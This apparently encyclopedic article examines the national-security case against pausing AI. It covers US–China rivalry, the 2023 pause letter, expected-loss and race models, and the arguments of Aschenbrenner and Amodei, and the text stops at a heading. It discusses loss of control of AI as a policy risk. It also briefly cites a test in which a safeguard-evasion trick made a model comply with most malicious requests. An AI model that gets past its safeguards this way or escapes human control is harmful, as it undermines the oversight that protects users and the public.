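# National-security trust in the state and distrust of foreign rivals in AI policy

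## What is the national-security case against pausing AI?

The national-security case against pausing AI is that a country that stopped developing more capable AI systems would hand the technology, and the power that comes with it, to a hostile rival. People make this argument mostly in the United States, and the rival they have in mind is nearly always China. Those who accept it usually want the government to help their country stay ahead, for instance by denying China advanced chips or working closely with the companies that build the best models. Some want the state to direct AI development.

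Vice President JD Vance briefly made this case in May 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. According to the interview transcript, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, he was worried about an arms race with the People's Republic of China. He asked, "if we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause", in which case Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

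Douthat's question assumed that AI was slipping out of control, so Vance could not answer that the danger was imaginary, and he did not try to. He said he had read the paper by an earlier podcast guest, whom Douthat described as prophesying AI-driven doom. Vance went no further than "I don't know", but many other people have turned that into a firm no.

### The terms of the debate

In this debate, a pause means halting the training of more capable AI systems, either by one state or by several together. Training is the stage at which developers build a model's abilities by running it over large amounts of data, so people could keep using existing models during a pause. Pacing is a milder policy under which developers continue below their maximum speed, perhaps because a government has limited their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down,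 what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes pacing from release delays, in which laboratories build as fast as ever but hold finished models back for longer testing.

People who want to pause or pace AI development are usually worried about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. People can repair misalignment as long as they can correct the system or switch it off. Loss of control means they can no longer do either.

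Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Governments take an interest in it because chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that customs officers can stop. Export controls are legal limits on foreign sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The United States placed controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened its rules again in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. One purpose of the controls is to preserve the American lead, which people measure in months of model capability or as a ratio of computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones.

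### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will give great military and economic power to the state that leads in it. This is a claim about AI.
2. If one's own country stopped, the rival would not, or it would sign an agreement and cheat. This is a claim about trust, namely distrust of the rival.
3. The rival's lead would be worse than the risk of continuing. This is partly about trust and partly about AI, since it weighs a judgement of a foreign government against an estimate of what AI systems might do.
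4. Therefore one's own country should continue, and should put the state to work to stay ahead. The conclusion leans on a further claim about trust, which often goes unstated: that one's own government would handle very powerful AI competently, lawfully and reversibly.

Most people on both sides accept that AI will bring power. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2023 that AI would be "the determining factor in all future great power competition". Some go further and expect a decisive advantage, meaning enough technological superiority for one state to dominate the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared it with nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against an AI race, quotes him but draws the opposite lesson. A state that believed its rival was about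 to gain such an advantage might attack first. Expecting AI to bring more power therefore strengthens the reason to want it but also makes the race more dangerous.

The claim about the rival involves predicting both what China would do if America paused alone and what it would do under a treaty, and people often confuse the two. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from March 2026, mocks this confusion. A supporter keeps proposing a mutual, monitored pause, and an opponent keeps arguing against a unilateral one. The dialogue quotes the campaign group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, all of whom want an international halt, and the supporter adds that almost nobody wants America to pause alone.

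At least one proposed halt would bind only the United States. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) recounts that Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in June 2026 to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. But PauseAI asks for a treaty, and the objection that China would not stop unasked doesn't answer that proposal. An opponent of a treaty has to argue that China would refuse to sign or would cheat without being detected. Jason Matheny, who headed the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, made a similar argument at the same Senate hearing. He thought it "close to impossible" to broker an international pause that anyone could verify.

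Vance has described a Chinese lead in AI as a military danger. In an interview with the broadcaster Glenn Beck, covered by Blaze News, he said he did not want Americans to arrive on a future battlefield with muskets and find the Chinese holding M-16s. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, suggested to the senators that the bigger consequence might be the character of the AI itself. He said Beijing requires generative models to display socialist characteristics and not to enable the overthrow of the state, and that AI built under those constraints could become the world standard. Senator Eric Schmitt spoke about mass surveillance.

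These harms differ enormously in size. Defeat in a war between great powers might be about as bad as losing control of AI. Widespread use of censored chatbots would make the world worse, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept a serious chance of losing control of AI to avoid it. So if the risk of continuing is large, the case against pausing has to rest on the largest of these harms, and examples of the smaller ones do little to support it.

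Defenders say less about their own government. Vance told Douthat that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership through the changes AI would bring, and that he hoped Pope Leo would provide it. Moral leadership is different from competence with a dangerous technology, but this is still an odd concession from someone who wants that technology to stay in American hands. A defender can reply that Washington only has to be better than Beijing. That seems a fair reason to continue developing AI, but it is a much weaker reason to give the state control of AI at home, because the alternative there is private American companies working under American law.

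### Three beliefs about misalignment, one conclusion

People who oppose a pause on these grounds disagree widely about misalignment.

Some people think an AI takeover is unlikely. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," President Trump said in September 2026, in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia. Huang has also called the risks of AI overblown, though his company would lose chip sales in a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* groups David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, with them, but his objection was slightly different. He suspected that the companies asking for rules wanted to lock out newer competitors, and he told them they were free to slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. People who consider a takeover a fantasy can easily conclude that a Chinese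 lead in AI is worse than the risk of continuing, because they think that risk is close to zero.

Others take the risk seriously but think a rival's victory would be worse. Rounds told the hearing that "the greater risk is taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead". He had earlier called the people asking for a moratorium "really bright". Vance's answer to Douthat may be another example. This version of the case depends most on distrust, because its holders accept that continuing is dangerous and must believe that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous.

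Some people also want a lead because they think it will make AI safer. Matheny told the senators that he wanted democracies to stay ahead and to put guardrails in place, with licensing for powerful models and chip controls to delay China. In that testimony he worried about weapons and theft more than misalignment. He thought the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to fix their security before adversaries stole their models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to misalignment when he proposes that American companies slow down, but by no more than their lead.

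Someone who considers AI takeover a hoax can keep the lead indefinitely, but someone who wants the lead for the sake of safety must at some point use it to slow down, and so needs some idea of how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking about this in Washington, among people who favoured tighter export controls so that America could slow down later. None of them had a clear answer. Without one, "get ahead first" is a reason to put off slowing down in any year, even when the lead is large.

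### From the pause letter to the slowdown dispute

The exchange that set the pattern for this debate began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The dangers the signatories listed included propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control of civilisation.

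The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause was not meant to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May, including Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the letter contained nothing about China or about how anyone would verify that a laboratory had stopped.

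Rounds objected that a six-month pause would hold America back but not China, unless the Chinese Communist Party was prepared to show evidence that it would do the same. He estimated the disadvantage at "six months to a year", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*. Read literally, his condition left room for a mutual pause. On 30 March, General Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency, warned Congress against pausing, MeriTalk reported.

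By the time of the Senate hearing on 19 April, there was little prospect left of a mutual pause. Rounds asked the three witnesses whether anyone could expect competitors to take a break. Matheny's answer was about verification. Sankar asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days", apart from America having given up its advantage. Josh Lospinoso, whose company Shift5 works on the cybersecurity of weapon systems, called a pause impracticable and said adversaries would carry on. Shift5 and Sankar's company, Palantir, both do business with the military, so neither man was a disinterested judge of whether the United States should develop AI faster.

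No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian six months later that many corporate leaders had privately wanted one but were "trapped in this race to the bottom against each other", and that no company could pause alone. The senators had said much the same about countries. Tegmark saw this as a reason for governments to step in. Rounds was considering competition between countries, which no government oversees, and saw it as a reason to keep developing AI.

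The Trump administration turned the argument into policy. In Paris in February 2025, Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Fortune, 2025). On 23 July the White House published a national strategy titled "Winning the Race". The strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with a statement by Trump that national security requires America to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the accompanying release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, called winning the race "non-negotiable". The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025).

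AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI policy, classes the plan as applying mainly to government rather than private companies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The law firm Katten counted more than 90 federal actions in it, including faster construction of data centres and a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. Under this plan, the state mostly clears obstacles for the industry and sells its products abroad. That requires far less trust in the state than having officials direct or take over the development of the most capable AI.

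In 2023 the people asking for a slowdown were mostly academics and campaigners. In September 2026, after AI agents had carried out a series of hacks, Amodei called for pacing and several of his chief competitors agreed. Washington gave the same reply as before. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) relays Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and House Speaker Mike Johnson's argument that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing also rejected the proposal.

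On 30 November Anthropic unilaterally postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). So one company can pause alone, at least briefly. But the delay is a poor test of the fear that Vance described, because six weeks is much shorter than the lead ChinaTalk estimates and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research.

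## How can trust settle the question whatever the risk of misalignment?

Only the first step of the case against pausing is purely about AI. The other steps depend at least partly on what someone thinks of their own government or a rival's. For some people those judgements settle the question, and they would want their country to race whether they put the chance of losing control of AI at 1% or at 30%. Substitution here means that judgements of trust settle a policy conclusion in this way, whatever the estimated risk of misalignment.

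Trust can outweigh the risk of misalignment when someone considers both that risk and the danger from a foreign rival, and judges the rival to be worse. It can displace the risk when the rival takes up so much attention that nobody considers the danger from AI at all. It can also bias estimates of the risk when people assume that AI is safer when those they trust control it. The first of these is the easiest to express as arithmetic.

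### A small model of a unilateral slowdown

The following model is this reference's own illustration. Its numbers come from no study, and their only purpose is to show how the judgements fit together. Suppose that a country must choose between racing and slowing down alone, and that either it or its rival ends up leading in AI. The expected loss is the harm of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

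Expected loss = w[c + (1 − c)D] + (1 − w)[m + (1 − m)G]

- w is the chance that the rival leads.
- c is the chance of loss of control if the rival leads, and m is the same chance if one's own side leads.
- D is the harm of the rival's dominance, supposing it keeps control of its AI.
- G is the harm one's own state would do with the technology.

Loss of control counts as 1, so D = 0.5 means the rival's dominance would be half as bad as losing control of AI. People who distrust the rival will choose a high D, and people who trust their own state will choose a low G.

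Suppose racing keeps the rival's chance of leading at 10% but carries a 20% risk of losing control of one's own AI. Slowing down cuts that risk to 10% but raises the rival's chance to 30%. Let c be 20%, D 0.5 and G 0.05. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.276 from racing and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.145 = 0.2815 from slowing down, so the two options are nearly tied.

Now keep all the misalignment figures and change only the trust figures:

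| View of the two governments | D | G | Loss from racing | Loss from slowing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.276 | 0.2815 | Racing, barely |
| Milder view of the rival | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.260 | 0.2335 | Slowing |
| Harsher view of the rival | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.3535 | Racing |
| Less trust in one's own state | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.456 | 0.439 | Slowing |

People holding these four views agree completely about AI, and no new finding about misalignment would settle their dispute unless it changed the risk figures. From the starting point, slowing becomes the better choice if D falls below about 0.47 or G rises above about 0.11. A fairly small doubt about one's own government is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion.

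### When the estimate of risk drops out

Suppose that slowing down would not make one's own AI any safer, and that both countries are equally likely to lose control, so that c = m. The chance of loss of control is then m whatever anyone does, and the formula shrinks to m + (1 − m)[wD + (1 − w)G]. Subtracting the loss from racing from the loss from slowing leaves

Extra loss from slowing = (increase in w) × (1 − m) × (D − G)

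As long as the risk of misalignment, m, is below 100%, its size doesn't affect whether racing or slowing down is better. Anyone who thinks the rival would do more harm than their own state should race, and anyone who thinks their own state would do more harm should slow down. With the starting figures for trust, the extra loss from slowing down is 0.089 if m is 1% and 0.009 if m is 90%. The choice matters much less at 90% because AI would probably go out of control either way, but racing is still better.

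Some people believe that slowing down would bring no safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task, but they set out this argument for racing. Researchers who try to prevent misalignment may need more capable AI systems, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, a slowdown would delay their work too. Someone who accepts that reasoning can decide by comparing the two governments. But even this purest case of substitution depends on a belief about how misalignment gets solved, and someone who gave up that belief would have to consider the size of m again.

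### When beliefs about risk matter again

If slowing does reduce the risk, distrust can settle the question only up to a point. At D = 0.9, with the other starting figures, the expected loss is 0.308 from racing and 0.3775 from slowing. Even if slowing removed one's own misalignment risk, its expected loss would be 0.311, still higher than that of racing. This might suggest that no argument about misalignment could move a person this afraid of the rival.

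But doubling every misalignment figure reverses the result, to 0.481 for racing and 0.450 for slowing. Halving a 40% risk removes 20 percentage points, whereas halving a 20% risk removes only 10, and the rival's dominance is no worse than before. If slowing always halves the risk, the person with D = 0.9 should race as long as the chance of losing control by racing is below about 34%. At D = 0.3 the limit is about 13%. So a person with D = 0.9 can ignore a dispute over whether the risk is 1% or 30%, but not one over whether it is 30% or 40%.

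At the doubled figures, slowing is the better choice even at D = 1. Someone who favours racing would have to rate the rival's dominance at about 1.16, which is worse than loss of control. That is hard to defend if loss of control could mean human extinction. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which a state treats a rival's dominance and loss of control as equally bad, and so accepts a 10% risk from its own AI to avoid a 20% chance that China builds it first.

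Distrust of one's own government can also settle the question. If D and G are equal, the country loses nothing it values by letting the rival lead, so a slowdown that halves the risk is better however small the risk is.

### Slowing down together

So far this section has assumed that the rival races regardless. In a mutual slowdown, each side has to guess what the other will do. People who oppose a mutual slowdown usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, both end up worse off than if they had slowed. In a stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma, each side prefers to slow if the other slows and to race if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

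The same illustration can produce either game. For the very distrustful person, D = 0.9 and G = 0.05. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of leading if both sides do the same thing, 30% if only the person's own side slows, and 3% if only the rival slows. Slowing halves the risk for whichever side does it.

| What the two sides do | Loss if racing carries a 20% risk | Loss if racing carries a 5% risk |
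|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0.222 | 0.157 |
| Own side races, rival slows | 0.260 | 0.122 |
| Both race | 0.308 | 0.178 |
| Own side slows, rival races | 0.378 | 0.323 |

With the 20% risk this is a stag hunt, since slowing is the best response to a rival that slows. With the 5% risk it is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is best whatever the rival does. (The rival has its own table, which may look different.) The person is equally hostile to the rival in both columns, but a different kind of distrust matters in each. In the prisoner's dilemma, fear of what the rival would do with a lead is reason enough to race, and a promise to slow is worthless unless someone can enforce it. In the stag hunt, the choice depends on whether the person expects the rival to keep its promise. People often confuse these two kinds of distrust, but a government might be brutal and still honour a treaty that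 suited it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. They start with 4 points for racing alone, 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. They lower the score for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the leader would gain a decisive advantage when its rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

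That's true only in a strict sense. If the rival holds back, racing and not racing both score 3. If the rival races, racing scores 1 and not racing scores 0, so a country never does worse by racing. The argument therefore depends heavily on their further claim that a country can influence its rival, by not frightening it into a race and by offering cooperation or threatening deterrence. They take no position on what to do about an opponent that is certain to race.

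Other models show more precisely how the risk of disaster changes the game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a version in which two players are either always safe or always unsafe. An outcome is stable if neither player would gain by switching alone. If unsafe development brings disaster less than 51.5% of the time, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. Above 92.1%, the only one is for both to be safe, and between those levels both outcomes are stable. These thresholds depend on the size of the prize in the game, so they don't carry over to real AI.

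*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. It fixes the chance that racing ends in a loss of control at 15% and varies how much harm that would do, measured against a safe victory worth 1. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, its formulas give a lower threshold of about 1.6 and an upper one of about 8.9. If the harm is below 1.6, both states race. If it is above 8.9, each should pause even while the other races. Trust decides whether they race only when the harm falls between the two thresholds. When winning matters less, at 0.7 on the paper's scale, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

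When one state is well ahead, however, the leader may find it sensible to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. For anyone who thinks China would exploit American restraint, this case is more worrying than the stag hunt, because mutual trust wouldn't fix it. The work is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. The formulas are easy to check, but the 15% is a judgement, and the states in the model choose only once.

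Danger alone may not stop a race that has begun. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that decide how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. A greater hazard favours pacing, but both firms can keep racing even when safety research moves nearly as fast as AI can be developed, because each firm's racing gives the other a reason to race.

### Racing to the Precipice

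The best-known model of this kind is much older. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out to find how much safety competing teams would give up in order to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
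2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
3. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it does not care who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

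When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they don't cut safety at all.

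With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the chance is zero. With five teams, the same drop in enmity lowers the chance from 80% to 60%. Every team knows exactly how much danger each cut in safety brings in both cases, so the difference is due to enmity alone.

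Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model corresponds roughly to D in the expected-loss model. Their model has no equivalent of G, because every team in it regards its own success as entirely good. It also leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe people who preferred a disaster to a rival's victory.

Their most surprising result is that disaster can become more likely when all the teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. If it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where e is enmity. A lead of 0.3 therefore supports a safety level of 0.6 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 when enmity is 1. For two teams with μ = 1, knowing each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% at full enmity, and from zero to about 42% at half enmity.

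This does not necessarily count against letting rivals inspect each other's AI projects, because these teams cannot make agreements and use what they learn only to work out how many corners to cut. Countries trying to slow down together would need the information for a different purpose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in research on pacing, hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain.

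### When the rival takes up all the attention

In all these models, people weigh the danger from AI before they decide, whereas in displacement they never consider it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) unintentionally illustrates this. It gives each competing economy a security goal equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Any country that pauses alone becomes less secure by this measure, so each country does less for safety than would be best for the world. The paper's explanation is that domination by an opponent is an immediate risk, while misalignment is a prospective one. But the goal has no term for loss of control, so a government with this goal would act the same whether that risk were 1% or 90%.

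Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, developed a theory of why governments come to think like this. He drew on the idea of securitization, in which leaders win acceptance for extraordinary measures by presenting something as a threat to the survival of a nation or of humanity. In his dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argued that these two accounts compete, and that the great powers fail to protect humanity when the national one wins and they fear "the Other" more than the threat they share.

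Sears thought three conditions decide which account wins: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the people promoting each account have at home, and what political leaders believe about threats. He studied the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the negotiations for the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) fits the theory well. In a passage quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he writes that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Word counts are weak evidence, and Aschenbrenner does discuss losing control of AI and hopes to use part of an American lead to work on safety. The theory gives a reason to doubt that hope, because a government that sees its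 lead as a matter of national survival will find it very hard to give any of it up. The United States, for example, continued the Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb programme had failed.

The obvious reply is that a threat can be both national and global. A country whose people died in an AI catastrophe would not have been secure in any sense. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, takes this point from Sears's work and puts it as "existential security is national security". Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues similarly about nuclear weapons that national and existential security are often intertwined, and that neglecting humanity's survival eventually defeats the purpose of national security. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* applies the same reasoning to smaller dangers, arguing that if careless AI development threw America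 into chaos while China stayed stable, America would have lost the contest it was trying to win.

This reply works against displacement, because people who overlook loss of control when they focus on the rival are making a mistake even by the standards of national security. It doesn't work against outweighing, where people have already counted loss of control as a disaster for their own country.

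Sears's evidence also has weak points. Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. For someone who distrusts China, that example is a reason to keep considering what a rival might do. Belfield adds that treating something as a security emergency can help governments cooperate but can also justify illegitimate policies. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise the same worry in the subtitle of *Existential security*, where they ask whether the idea means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". People who expect their own state to misuse AI have reason to be wary of emergency powers, whether they are claimed for the sake of humanity or the nation.

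Observers often can't tell whether someone has weighed the risk or forgotten it. Vance could have been doing either when he answered a question about AI slipping out of control by talking about China. One way to find out is to ask the person how large the risk would have to be to change their mind. Someone who has weighed it should be able to give at least a rough figure, as the person with D = 0.9 could say "about a third".

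### When trust changes the estimate

A person's opinion of governments can also be built into the figures they give. In the near-tie, where D = 0.5 and G = 0.05, someone who dislikes the rival might also assume that its engineers are reckless and raise c from 20% to 40%. The loss is then 0.286 from racing and 0.3115 from slowing, which turns the near-tie into a clear preference for racing. If they instead have great faith in their own country's laboratories and halve both figures for m, the loss is 0.191 from racing and 0.248 from slowing.

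Both changes look like beliefs about AI, and neither alters D or G. If this person said they favoured racing because the risk of misalignment was low, they would be sincere and their arithmetic would be correct, but their estimate of the risk would have come from their opinion of the two governments. Conversely, people who distrust their own government or its technology companies can assume that anything those institutions build will go wrong.

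People can reasonably give different risk estimates for different countries, because one country's laboratories might test their systems more thoroughly, or its courts and press might expose failures sooner. An estimate is biased when it shifts more than such evidence justifies. A fair test would describe an AI system and its safeguards, ask people how likely humans are to lose control of it, and only then reveal which country built it to see whether their estimates change. Surveys that only ask people about risk and trust cannot separate the two as cleanly, because someone who fears AI may come to distrust the governments that promote it.

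## Why do some who fear misalignment still want a national lead?

Some people who worry seriously about misalignment want the United States to lead because they think a lead would give it time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. A country two years ahead of its rivals can stop for six months to make its AI systems safer and still be in front, which it couldn't do with a lead of two months. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei have made the best-known versions of this argument. Both versions fail if the leader never slows down.

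### Aschenbrenner's two years and two months

Aschenbrenner makes his case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Situational Awareness. He expects what he calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself very quickly until it is superintelligent, meaning far smarter than any human. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

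He compares the result with the Gulf War. The US-led coalition and Iraq had similar numbers of troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and by his figures the coalition lost 292 people while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces, because better sensors could find hidden submarines and better missile defences could stop any surviving missiles. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

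The Gulf War is good evidence of what a gap of decades in weapons can do, but it isn't evidence that a lead of a year or two in AI would open such a gap. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that AI-driven drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers as well as a good model, and that one country could lead in models while another led in robotics. Aschenbrenner's answer is that robots would build the factories too. They may eventually, but that would take time, which a rival could use to catch up.

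Aschenbrenner did not think the American lead was safe. He thought China could outbuild the United States, since it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire US has, and could already make AI chips that were only two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's. Outbuilding the US looks harder now. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that wants tighter chip controls, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China could also catch up through theft. Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and he thought a spy could pass on the essential recipe in a one-hour call. Stealing a model that could do AI research would save China from having to train its own.

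He thinks a treaty on AI safety is unrealistic. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. He compares a treaty on superintelligence to an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, under which the first country to cheat could overpower everyone else. He adds that governments worried enough about AI to negotiate would also understand how much they could gain by breaking the agreement.

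This argument doesn't require an especially low opinion of China, because any government might give in to the same temptation. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. His claim that America must win relies more on distrust of China. He points to mass surveillance, the detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong, and he fears that a dictator with perfectly loyal robot police could never be overthrown. But he also writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, which is a reason to worry about an American government too. His answer is a government project under constitutional checks, and that depends heavily on trust in the state.

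Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of misalignment might require the leader, at some critical moment in the intelligence explosion, to delay by six months or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. A healthy lead would give it time to do this, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly race ahead. Once it was clear that America would win, America would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return America would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits.

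This argument partly undermines itself. If a few months can be decisive, giving up six of them is a serious gamble for a government that doesn't know exactly how far behind its rival is. A two-year lead could absorb that loss, but ChinaTalk estimates the present lead at only six or seven months. The timing is also awkward, because the leader has to slow down in the middle of the intelligence explosion, before it knows that it has won.

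### Amodei before the summer of 2026

Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, asked Amodei how someone from a community that had warned for years about racing could support export controls. Amodei replied with an example much like Aschenbrenner's. If the United States were two years ahead of China, he said, perhaps it could spend six months of that time making sure its systems were safe. If the two countries were level, both would keep going because AI was worth so much to them. He called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

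A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for safety, so Amodei preferred to hold China back with export controls, though he admitted the plan might be futile. In an essay the month before, he had argued that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a cheap and capable model, made those controls more important than ever.

He was less dismissive of agreements than Aschenbrenner. He told ChinaTalk that a law can bind every American company, but no higher authority can bind the United States and China. Still, he could imagine treaties making AI about 10% safer, and thought that would be worthwhile. He said a real pause would require compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, and told people who wanted a pause that their first task should be to produce that evidence. So even then, his opposition to a pause depended partly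 on what he believed about AI.

He was no less afraid of China a year later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and named China as the country most likely to overtake America. He ranked AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of an AI company. He also called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going.

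In May 2026 Anthropic said it wanted American AI models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. The company describes two futures. In one, the United States gets that lead by stopping chip smuggling, cutting off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and curbing distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one. In the other, the loopholes stay open and China trails by a few months.

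Anthropic gives two safety reasons for preferring the larger lead. In a close race, companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects China to engage more productively on safety when America is well ahead. The first reason is plausible and matches earlier arguments by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Anthropic offers little support for the second, and a Chinese government that thought it was falling behind might just as easily refuse to talk.

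The paper also claims that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But this test measured what people can make a model do, and a model that refuses to help criminals could still be misaligned.

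The paper hardly discusses how America would use its lead. Anthropic recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, none of which would slow an American laboratory. In the better future the paper describes, the lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back, so it has a commercial reason to want the lead whether or not anyone uses it for safety work.

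### What changed in September

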